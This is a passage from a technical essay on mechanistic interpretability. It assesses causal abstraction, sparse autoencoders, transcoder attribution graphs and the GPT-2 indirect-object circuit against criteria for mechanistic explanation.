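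IIA can detect differences that ordinary accuracy misses. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that takes two true-or-false inputs and gives the right answer in all four cases. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, so there are 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 possible swaps. The network and the algorithm disagree after six swaps, which gives an IIA of 81.25% and shows that the network computes the right function in a different way from the algorithm.

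An IIA score is hard to interpret without knowing how well a wrong algorithm would do. If the adding network's neurons store b + c and the researcher believes they store a + b, the outputs agree only when a and c change by the same amount, which happens in 6.7% of pairs. For a network that answers yes or no, a wrong algorithm could agree half the time by chance, so a score of 60% would mean much less than it would for the adding network.

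The average can also hide a pattern in the errors. Suppose the algorithm predicts the adding network perfectly when the inserted S is below 15 and always fails when it is 15 or more. Only ten of the 100 combinations of a and b reach 15, so the IIA would be 90%, even though the algorithm would explain how the network adds only for sums below 15.

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a harder task in their 2021 paper. A network is given two sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", and classifies whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A known algorithm does this by comparing matching phrases and combining the results. BERT, a transformer language model, reached 88% accuracy after further training, and an older type of network reached 46%. Interchange interventions showed that BERT's causal structure partly matched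 the algorithm's and that the other network's didn't.

This is good evidence that BERT's success didn't come from memorised sentence pairs alone. The comparison with the other network adds less, because a network that can't do the task is unlikely to follow an algorithm for doing it. Comparing two networks with equal accuracy would reveal more.

### When a variable is spread across neurons

So far the alignment map has assigned S to its own neurons. Training rarely produces such a tidy arrangement. Suppose two neurons in the adding network both carry a mixture of S and c:

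p = 2S + c

q = S + 2c

output = (p + q)/3

On (1, 2, 3), p and q are both 9, and on (4, 5, 6) they are 24 and 21. Swapping only p gives an output of 11, swapping only q gives 10, and swapping both gives 15. None of these is 12, so it looks as if the network doesn't use the algorithm.

But the researcher can recover S as (2p − q)/3 and c as (2q − p)/3, and use these formulas to change S from 3 to 9 while keeping c at 3. That makes p = 21 and q = 15, and the output is 12.

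*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents a method that searches for such combinations automatically. It rotates the space of a layer's activations, as one might rotate the axes of a graph, and then swaps values along the new axes. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network that had to decide whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation. Two circles and two squares match because the objects in each pair are the same. A circle with a square and a star with a cross also match, because the objects in each pair differ. A natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers couldn't find groups of neurons that corresponded to the comparisons within pairs, but they did find counterparts for them after a rotation.

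Whether a network implements an algorithm therefore depends on which alignment maps are allowed. Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps. The class needs some limit, because if any function can serve as an alignment map, almost any algorithm fits almost any network. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) likewise calls an algorithm a faithful interpretation of a network only relative to a particular alignment.

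Linear maps are not always enough, though most interpretability researchers assume they are. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences learned to store each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude, and no linear map separates the two. Researchers could instead decide which maps to allow as 3M++ does, by measuring how networks that differ only in their initial weights map onto each other. When Thobani and colleagues did this with AlexNets, linear maps weren't the best.

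### Why an implemented algorithm may still not explain

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept a permissive definition of implementation, but they deny that every implemented algorithm explains much. They think it would be hard to ask for more than causal abstraction if the goal were to explain one fixed set of outputs from one network. But researchers usually want to know what the network will do on new inputs or after more training, and an alignment map fitted to a narrow set of inputs may fail when the inputs change.

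One study they cite tested this with networks that judge whether a price lies between two numbers. Researchers used linear maps to locate the relevant variables, then checked whether those variables still worked when the price was in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The check helped them predict when the network would answer correctly. Roughly, it succeeded when it used the same algorithm on the new prompt.

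The goal of prediction also affects how to treat a network's errors. Suppose the adding network follows the algorithm except that it treats 9 + 9 as 17. A more complicated algorithm that included this error would match the network exactly. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the simpler algorithm may still predict unfamiliar cases better, and it lets us call 17 a mistake. But it can't explain why the network makes that mistake.

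### From a circuit to a brain

The two mappings are easy to conflate in the pair-matching task, which psychologists use to study abstract thought in children and chimpanzees. Some doubted that a neural network could learn the task, but a trained network implements the algorithm they had in mind. This proves that a neural network can learn the algorithm, but it doesn't establish whether children use it.

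Researchers would need two mappings to connect the algorithm to a child's brain through the network, one from algorithm to network and one from network to brain, and both would have to preserve the effects of interventions. If changing S in the algorithm matches a change in the network, and that change matches one in the brain, then the algorithm also maps onto the brain. The link between network and brain is usually much weaker. A linear map fitted to recordings doesn't show that matching interventions have matching effects.

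The second mapping would also have to include the activations that the circuit uses. Because a linear map can ignore some of the network's units, a high score might come entirely from units outside the circuit. Researchers would need to show that the activations assigned to S and some brain activity predict each other on the task the circuit is supposed to explain.

For language, even the weaker link is uncertain. Suzuki and Sugawara report that transformers predict brain responses to sentences fairly well, but that a later analysis of the same data attributed much of this success to simple properties such as sentence length and word position. Neuroscientists also disagree about where the brain's basic language areas begin and end, so it is unclear which layer should match which area. A language model's circuit for subject-verb agreement currently has no well-defined counterpart to look for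 in the brain.

Hu and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, taking a hypothesis from the network and testing it without the network. The pair-matching algorithm, for instance, uses the same comparison whatever the objects are. A child who uses it on shapes and faces, and who can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, should also be able to match pairs of arrows. If the child can't, the algorithm doesn't correctly describe that child, even if it describes the network perfectly.

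## Are the parts named in a circuit real parts of the network?

Clause (a) of 3M requires every box in a circuit diagram to correspond to something real in the network. Attention heads and neurons easily pass most of Craver's tests for real parts. Each has its own weights, which don't change between inputs, and researchers can record its output, ablate it or use it to change a prediction.

Many neurons are hard to label because they do several unrelated jobs. If one neuron responds to French text, computer code and people's names, the label "detects French" will be right on some prompts and wrong on others. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for attention heads and whole MLP blocks, which play many unrelated roles across different kinds of text.

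### Superposition

A leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by spreading each property over several of them. Suppose a network has only two numbers to record three properties. It can give each property its own direction: (1, 0) for French, (−0.5, 0.87) for code and (−0.5, −0.87) for names. To read a property, a later component takes a weighted sum of the two numbers, with the property's direction as the weights, and treats a negative result as zero.

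| Present in the text | Stored numbers | French | Code | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Code | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| French and code | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when only one property is present. When two occur together, each reads as half its true strength, but this causes little error overall if properties rarely occur together. The first stored number changes with all three properties, so anyone who studied it alone would not find a single role for it. If networks work like this, the directions are better candidates for parts than the neurons are.

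### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Sparse autoencoders are the most common tool for finding such directions. In the form given by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, an autoencoder takes a list of activations x, converts it into a much longer list of feature strengths f, and uses f to rebuild the activations as x̂:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

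x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets many of the strengths to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so the rebuilt activations are a sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights to minimise:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that rises as more features are active or as they become stronger. This objective rewards a short and accurate description of the activations. It has no term for how the network uses them, so the description may not divide them as the network does.

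Leask and colleagues illustrate the danger with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, while a larger one might learn nine, one for each combination. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the penalty is λ times the sum of the feature strengths. Describing a blue square with two features incurs a penalty of 2λ, whereas a single "blue square" feature of length 1 pointing halfway between them needs a strength of 1.41 and incurs a penalty of only 1.41λ. Both descriptions are exact, so the lower penalty makes training favour the combined feature, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

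### Are the features unique?

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list the assumptions researchers must make when they treat these features as causes of behaviour: the autoencoder recovers the network's own features rather than an arbitrary rotation of them, it misses none that matter, and the features do not break down into simpler ones. Leask and colleagues found evidence against all of these assumptions.

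Autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2, an early language model, learned partly different features. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657 (43%) had no close match in another with 768, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Lin and Liu put the share at about a third. One of the features missing from the smaller autoencoder responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding the unmatched features to the smaller autoencoder cut its error by almost 10%, so it had missed real information about the activations.

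Leask and colleagues tested whether large features break down into other features by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of an autoencoder with 49,152 features. A feature for Albert Einstein was roughly a combination of features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. But such combinations accounted for only 55% of the variance in the original directions. Many large features are therefore partly composite, but this doesn't show that they are only combinations of other features.

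Features also vary with an autoencoder's random starting weights, not just its size. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on another GPT-2 layer, changing only those weights. About 52% of the 16,384 features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

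Removing the unstable features damaged the network's predictions far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones, a ratio chosen to allow for how rarely the unstable features are active. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns such as punctuation and word fragments. Although their individual directions changed between runs, together they occupied much the same subspace, a restricted set of directions within the layer.

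Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic labelling still produced plausible descriptions of many features, but hardly any features were stable across runs. So a plausible description is very weak evidence that a feature is a real part of the network, and stability across runs is better evidence.

Even so, Craver's test for a real part requires independent methods, and all 96 runs used the same one. A simpler type of autoencoder produced 81% stable features from the same layer, but rebuilt the activations less accurately. Stability therefore depends on the autoencoder as well as on the network.

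### Can a part be spread over many neurons?

A defender of features can reply that a part spread over many neurons is still a part. Mechanists never required parts to be compact, and neuroscientists accepted long ago that groups of neurons can jointly carry information. Hu and colleagues cite prefrontal cortex recordings in which researchers could still read task variables from the population after excluding every neuron individually selective for them. The adding network described earlier likewise stored a + b in a combination of two neurons.

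This reply defeats the objection that features are unreal because they are distributed, but it does not show that any particular feature is a part, because a researcher can read and change any of the infinitely many directions in a layer's activations. The combination in the adding network was a good candidate because the rest of the network used it as the algorithm required.

A stable feature is a good candidate for a real part of the network if removing it changes the network's predictions in the expected way. If features are unstable, the subspace they share is a better candidate than the individual features. A diagram could show that subspace as one box, but it should not have a separate box for each direction that one training run happened to find.

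The "Einstein" feature needs a further test, in which only its "Germany" ingredient is changed. If later components use the feature as a unit, this change should disrupt everything the network does with Einstein. If they use the ingredients separately, it should affect answers about nationality and leave answers about physics mostly alone. Leask and colleagues' advice to choose an autoencoder's size to suit the task is sensible for someone who wants a useful tool, but clause (a) requires evidence about which units the network uses.

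### How researchers build an attribution graph

Autoencoders divide a layer's activations into features but don't describe how those features produce the next layer's. Ameisen and colleagues therefore used *transcoders*, which predict an MLP's output from its input through a set of sparse features. Their version is a *cross-layer* transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one.

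They ran the original network on a large body of text and recorded what went into and came out of each MLP. They then trained the transcoder to reproduce all the MLP outputs, with a penalty for using many features at once. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder's predictions gives a *replacement model*, which keeps the original attention heads. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research network had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on a typical token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model Anthropic released in 2024, had 30 million, with about 235 active.

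The replacement model makes mistakes, and they accumulate from layer to layer. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model* with two corrections. The first is an error term, which is the difference between an MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. If the real value is 5.0 and the features supply 4.2, the error term is 0.8. The second correction freezes the attention patterns. Each head keeps the attention weights it had when the original network processed the prompt, whatever happens to the features. (The researchers also freeze the scaling factors that normalise the residual stream.)

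With these quantities fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is a simple product:

contribution = activation of the source feature × weight from source to target

A feature active at 3 with a weight of 0.5 to a target feature contributes 1.5 to that target. The sum of these contributions determines whether the target feature is active and how strongly. An *attribution graph* shows these contributions as arrows running from the prompt's tokens, through features and error terms, to the predicted next token.

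Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. They convert each contribution into a share of the receiving feature's total input, ignoring sign, and multiply the shares along each path to the output. If feature A supplies 40% of feature B's input, and B supplies half of the output's input, the path from A through B has a strength of 0.2. A feature's influence is the sum of the strengths of all its paths to the output. The researchers keep enough of the most influential features to account for about 80% of the total influence, then prune the arrows between them in a similar way. This leaves roughly a tenth of the features, which they then group by hand according to similar roles.

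The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original network. To test it, researchers suppress a group of features in the original, often by reversing the sign of the group's contribution, and measure the effect on other features and on the output. Some of these checks are nearly guaranteed to succeed because, with attention frozen, a feature's direct effect on the next one depends on the same fixed weights that the researchers used to draw the arrow between them. Effects further along the path, especially on the network's answer, are the informative ones.

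### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues applied the method to the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes with 95. The graph has several parallel pathways. On one, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates features for a sum ending in 5. Other pathways work with approximate sizes, and one of them leads to a feature for sums near 92, which combined with the final digit 5 gives 95.

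We should expect the original network to have some intermediate step like the transcoder's "6 + 9" step. A feature that adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold can't recognise "the sum is 5" in one step. If it responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because its totals for the first two cases add up to the same amount as its totals for the other two. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the network's own neurons have the same limit.

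Suppressing the features for either final digit shut down the final-digit pathway and left the approximate one mostly intact, as the graph predicts. With the 6 suppressed, the network confidently output 98, which is consistent with doubling the remaining digit, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. Doubling would give 92 with the 9 suppressed, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the network output 91. The graph correctly predicted which pathway would fail but not the resulting answer, which an algorithm must predict to pass an interchange intervention.

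*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports a check that comes closer to this standard. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin", and the graph includes an intermediate group of features for Texas. When the researchers suppressed this group and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the network answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that something in the original network plays the role of the Texas group, although the graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses it.

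### How often does the method work?

These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the network was doing.

Without prompt-specific corrections, the largest replacement for the 18-layer network chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, but the two results aren't directly comparable because that test used a different network and the researchers' own prompts.

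Frozen attention causes one of the clearest failures. When a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the network predicts "Sally", much as the two-layer transformer continues A B C A B with C. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for this prompt, arrows run from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction. But the graph takes the attention pattern as given, so it doesn't explain why the network attended to "Sally" rather than some other word. It therefore leaves out the most important step of an induction circuit. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

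Error terms can also hide the mechanism. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled-spelling request for malware, almost everything in the graph at the scrambled tokens was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

### Do attribution graphs meet 3M?

A feature in an attribution graph is part of the transcoder, which substitutes for part of the original network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the graph explains this substitute, and explains the original only if the substitute is faithful. Matching outputs can't establish that it is faithful, as the earlier example of the artificial network that imitated a pyramidal cell shows.

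The local replacement model matches the original exactly on its prompt, but only because the error terms correct every difference. A replacement with no features would also match exactly, since the error terms would supply the whole output of every MLP.

The error terms and attention patterns are also specific to one prompt. If the prompt changes from 36 + 59 to 47 + 28, researchers must run the original network again to get new ones. The local replacement model therefore fails the first condition of 3M++, which requires a model to run on new inputs. The general replacement model runs on new inputs, but it often gives a different answer from the original network.

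Cross-layer features raise a further problem for clause (a). On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's counterpart, a graph built from single-layer transcoders contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read but, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, it misrepresents the original network's organisation if that network strengthens the signal step by step.

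They also tested the match more generally by making the same small changes in the local replacement and the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. On 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original. So the graphs are much better than guesses, but they are less reliable for long paths than for short ones.

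### Does the replacement compute the same way?

A replacement can match a layer's outputs but compute them differently if some of the inputs always vary together. Suppose a layer computes 2x, and another input, y, happens to equal x throughout the training text. A replacement that computes x + y will match the layer on all of that text. When both inputs are 3, for example, each gives 6. If a researcher then raises x alone to 4, the original gives 8 and the replacement gives 7.

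The two can be told apart by their *Jacobians*, which record how much a slight change in each input changes each output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a proposal to penalise differences between the two Jacobians during training.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) uses Jacobians to test existing transcoders for the open language models Gemma, Qwen and Llama. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features are near-copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output weights. In late layers, these *neuron features* often make up more than half of all feature activity. They also account for most of the agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original MLP's, while the remaining features match the MLP's Jacobian poorly.

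The neuron features were also much more reproducible. In transcoders with about 32,000 features, 94% of the neuron features had a strong match in another training run, compared with about 9% of the rest. This result is worse than the one Gerasimov and colleagues found for autoencoders, though the two studies used different networks and tools.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then built replacements from the neurons themselves, keeping only the most active ones in each layer and adding a simple trained correction. These replacements matched the original network's next-token predictions more closely than the transcoders did, even though they reconstructed the activations less accurately. Some of what a transcoder learns therefore improves its reconstruction of the activations without making its behaviour more like the network's.

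Neurons are only a partial solution. They are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when strongly active, but their weaker activations still mix unrelated topics. Transcoders are also much better at isolating specific phrases. For about three-quarters of the two-word phrases tested, the best transcoder feature responded to the phrase at its peak activation, whereas neurons almost never did. So some of the features that make a graph easy to read are the ones we have the least reason to count as parts of the original network. This problem affects more of the graph in early layers, where neuron features are much rarer.

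Transcoders did better than autoencoders in a test on a network with known parts, but their match was still not close. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared the directions each tool found with the true ones. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for transcoders and 0.465 for autoencoders. A similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, halfway between a perfect match and no relation.

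### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for parts in the network's weights instead of its activations. It writes the weights as a sum of components, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. The network might use one component to add final digits and another to recall state capitals. A researcher could test this by removing the first component and checking whether the network can no longer add but still gives the capital of Texas correctly.

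This approach is attractive for clause (a) because, if the components add up exactly to the original weights, they describe the network itself rather than a stand-in that might work differently. Ameisen and colleagues reported in 2025 that such methods had shown initial success in small-scale settings.

But an exact sum doesn't make the components unique. A weight of 6 can be 5 + 1 or 4 + 2, and a table of weights can be split in infinitely many ways. Researchers still need a reason to prefer one split, such as that it uses as few components as possible on each input. As with autoencoders, they would then have to check that the simplest description also matches how the network works.

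## Do the arrows in a circuit stand for causal relations?

Clause (b) of 3M requires the arrows in a circuit diagram to correspond to causal relations, even if every box corresponds to a real part of the network. The most studied test case is a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated how the model continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject.

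They scored the network by its *logit difference*, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Logits are the raw numbers a network assigns to tokens before converting them into probabilities. The average difference over 100,000 such sentences was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The task is still a common test bed, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study why the network sometimes gets the answer wrong.

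### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 small follows a three-step algorithm: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Their circuit carries this out with 26 attention heads in seven classes. (The "S" in the fourth class stands for "subject".)

| Class of head | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
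| Duplicate token | Signal, at the second "John", that the name occurred earlier, and where |
| Induction | Send a similar signal, using the previous-token heads' record |
| S-inhibition (4 heads) | Pass this signal to the final word, "to", which steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover (3 heads) | Attend to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction |
| Negative name mover (2 heads) | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
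| Backup name mover (8 heads) | Copy the name if the ordinary name movers are missing |

They found these heads with *path patching*, a selective form of activation patching. Ordinary patching changes a head's output for every later component, whereas path patching changes it only for a chosen receiver. The replacement output comes from the same sentence with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". This keeps the grammar but removes the repeated name. If the logit difference then falls, the head was sending the receiver information the task requires.

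Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's final output. With that output as the receiver, patching three heads sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching two others raised it. They called the first group name movers and the second negative name movers. Next, they took as the receiver the name movers' queries, which determine the positions those heads attend to. Patching four earlier heads made the name movers attend more to "John", which identified the S-inhibition heads. Two further rounds led to the heads that detect the repetition.

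An arrow found in this way stands for a causal relation, but not necessarily a direct one. The patched paths avoid other attention heads but can run through MLPs, so an MLP may alter the signal on the way. The diagram omits the MLPs. GPT-2 small could still do the task when Wang and colleagues removed any one MLP after the first, but it failed when they removed all of them together.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

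To check the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over the three-name sentences. They then applied three criteria. Here N is the network, C is the circuit, F is the average logit difference, and K is any set of heads from the circuit. The symbol ∖ means "without".

*Faithfulness* requires |F(N) − F(C)| to be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the network's score.

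*Completeness* requires |F(N∖K) − F(C∖K)| to be small for every set K, meaning that the circuit C and the network N should perform similarly after the same components are removed from both. Suppose a network contains two identical circuits, either of which can do the task alone. A diagram of just one is perfectly faithful. But it is incomplete, because if we remove that circuit from both the diagram and the network, the diagram is empty and the network can still do the task using the other circuit.

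GPT-2 small has redundancy of this kind. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to copy the name. They added the eight strongest of these heads to the circuit as backup name movers.

Wang and colleagues couldn't test every set K, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Random sets and whole classes of heads produced small gaps. But when they built K one step at a time to make the gap as large as possible, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the network's original score. (The faithfulness score is also 87%, by coincidence.) The circuit therefore failed the completeness test. The sets that exposed the failure mixed heads from several classes, and they usually couldn't say what those heads had in common.

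*Minimality* requires every head in the circuit to matter once some set of other heads is removed. Each head changed the score by at least 1% of the original score. This test is easy to pass because the researchers could choose a different set for each head to make its contribution visible.

Choosing a circuit by faithfulness alone would have led to a worse diagram. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, even though it left out heads that affect the answer. The drop in score from leaving out a helpful head can offset the rise from leaving out a negative one.

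Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict an error. If the network relies on repetition, repeating the right name should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John hands something over. GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher in 23% of such cases, compared with 0.7% of ordinary ones. Adding another "John" instead reduced the error rate to 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors. This is good evidence that repetition matters. But when both names are repeated, the three-step algorithm would discard both and have nothing to output, whereas the network still ranked the right name higher 77% of the time.

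### Patches that open an unused route

Patching can also produce the expected change through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that returns its input. Of its three hidden units, the first and third copy the input, and the second is always zero. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the first unit has no effect on it.

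Suppose we run this network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5:

| What we patch | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction that combines the first and second equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Only the third unit carries the input to the output, yet the last patch works just as well. The values of the first two units add up to 1 in one run and 5 in the other, so the patch adds 2 to each to make up the difference of 4. Changing the first unit doesn't affect the output, but the second unit now has a value it never takes in normal use, and that value happens to produce the right output.

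Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used the automated search for directions described earlier to look for the signal that controls which position the name movers avoid. The search found a direction in an MLP that Wang and colleagues had judged unimportant. Patching it between sentences with the two names in opposite orders cut the logit difference by 46.7%. But most of this effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output, and without that part, patching cut the logit difference by 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly *raised* the logit difference. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, the search still found a direction, and it was more effective than the original one.

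Patching a direction in the residual stream worked much better, making the network name the wrong person in 74.8% of cases. The effect remained strong without the part of the direction that the name movers can't read. The S-inhibition heads write to this direction, and it closely resembles the one to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive. These results support a causal reading of the arrow from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers.

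The distinction between real and illusory routes depends partly on the choice of axes. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if we rotate the axes of the three-unit network, the illusory direction becomes the one that carries the signal. In GPT-2 small, though, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components. Alternatively, the MLP might really contain two opposing signals that normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because it would have to be true of almost every MLP between two communicating components.

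The 2021 version of Craver's test already rules out this mistake by requiring that a part's activity in an artificial experiment resemble its normal activity. The patched second unit fails this requirement because its value is always zero in normal operation. Interpretability researchers can run the same check by comparing patched activations with those from ordinary inputs. They can also patch the whole component, as Wang and colleagues did with attention heads. If the effect vanishes when they do this, a direction within the component is suspect.

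### When later components compensate

Ablation has the opposite weakness, since it can make an important component look unimportant. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how often this happens in ordinary text. They compared a head's *direct effect*, which is what it adds to the correct token's logit, with how far that logit fell after ablation. If a head adds 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3.

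They found this *self-repair* in several families of language model, mainly in the later layers. It was rarely complete, and it varied so much between tokens that most of the pattern is lost in an average. Sometimes the network overcompensated and did better without the head. They identified several causes, with different consequences for a circuit diagram.

One cause of self-repair is rescaling. A transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size before computing the logits. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the divisor is smaller and everything else ends up slightly larger. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, of which the head contributes 0.5, and the rescaling then adds 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so the ablation lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to rescaling,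 though they call the figure only a rough guide. The diagram needs no extra arrow for this effect, because no other component has taken over the head's function.

In other cases, a later component was already counteracting the head before the ablation. If a head adds 1 to the logit and some MLP neurons respond by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions and lowers the logit by only 0.3. This drop is the head's true overall effect, but the diagram should include an arrow from the head to those neurons.

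The backup name movers are a different case, because they take over a task that other heads normally do. Wang and colleagues suspected that the network learned this because its training procedure randomly switched components off. Rushing and Nanda suggest instead that several heads can respond to the same signal, and that the first one to act also marks the task as done. In support, they showed that the backup heads began to copy names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. They also observed the backups copying names in other kinds of text without any ablation, so "backup" describes these heads' role in one task, not in the network as a whole.

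Researchers can often find circuits despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that researchers often need only to separate important components from unimportant ones, and that a few components usually have far larger effects than the rest. A head that loses half its apparent effect may therefore still stand out. Researchers are most likely to miss borderline components and components that others replace completely.

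### What does a faithfulness score measure?

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) recalculated the indirect-object circuit's 87% faithfulness score with other ablation methods. Depending on the method, the same circuit could score above 100% or below 0%, which means it ranked the wrong name above the correct one.

The diagram makes claims about connections, but Wang and colleagues tested it by ablating whole heads. In a variation that bears directly on clause (b), Miller and colleagues instead ablated the omitted connections, at the word positions the diagram specifies, and the median score was well over 100%. Together, the omitted connections therefore normally reduce the network's preference for the right name, and a complete account of the score would have to include them.

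Some of the variation arises because different ablations suit different questions, and a connection may belong in the answer to one question but not another. Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages over the three-name sentences preserves what those sentences have in common, including the information that a name should come next. Setting the outputs to zero destroys that information too. Averaging is therefore suited to explaining why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John", and zeroing to explaining why it predicts "Mary" rather than any other word.

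Miller and colleagues confirmed this on tiny transformers with hand-written algorithms. One contained a connection that carried only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Patching in values from another input left this information unchanged, so the connection seemed unnecessary, but setting it to zero broke the algorithm. Three automated methods that search by patching had appeared to miss this connection, but they recovered the circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues compared their results with the circuit that is correct under patching.

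Other differences are purely statistical. Suppose a network scores 1 on one prompt and 7 on another, and its circuit scores 3 and 4. The circuit's average of 3.5 is 87.5% of the network's average of 4, but the percentages for the separate prompts are 300% and 57%, which average about 179%. Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. A good average therefore doesn't show that the circuit works like the network on any particular prompt. Some circuits also have poor averages. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another, where 1 is a perfect match.

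### Formal tests of circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced such scores with three statistical tests:

- *equivalence*: on a random prompt, the circuit and the network should be about equally likely to outscore each other;
- *independence*: once the circuit is gone, the rest of the network's performance should be unrelated to the original performance;
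- *minimality*: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a path added at random.

Two circuits built into transformers by hand passed all three tests. None of the four circuits discovered in trained networks passed the equivalence test. An induction circuit in a small transformer passed the other two tests, and a circuit for completing code documentation passed only minimality. The indirect-object circuit and a circuit for choosing a later year failed all three.

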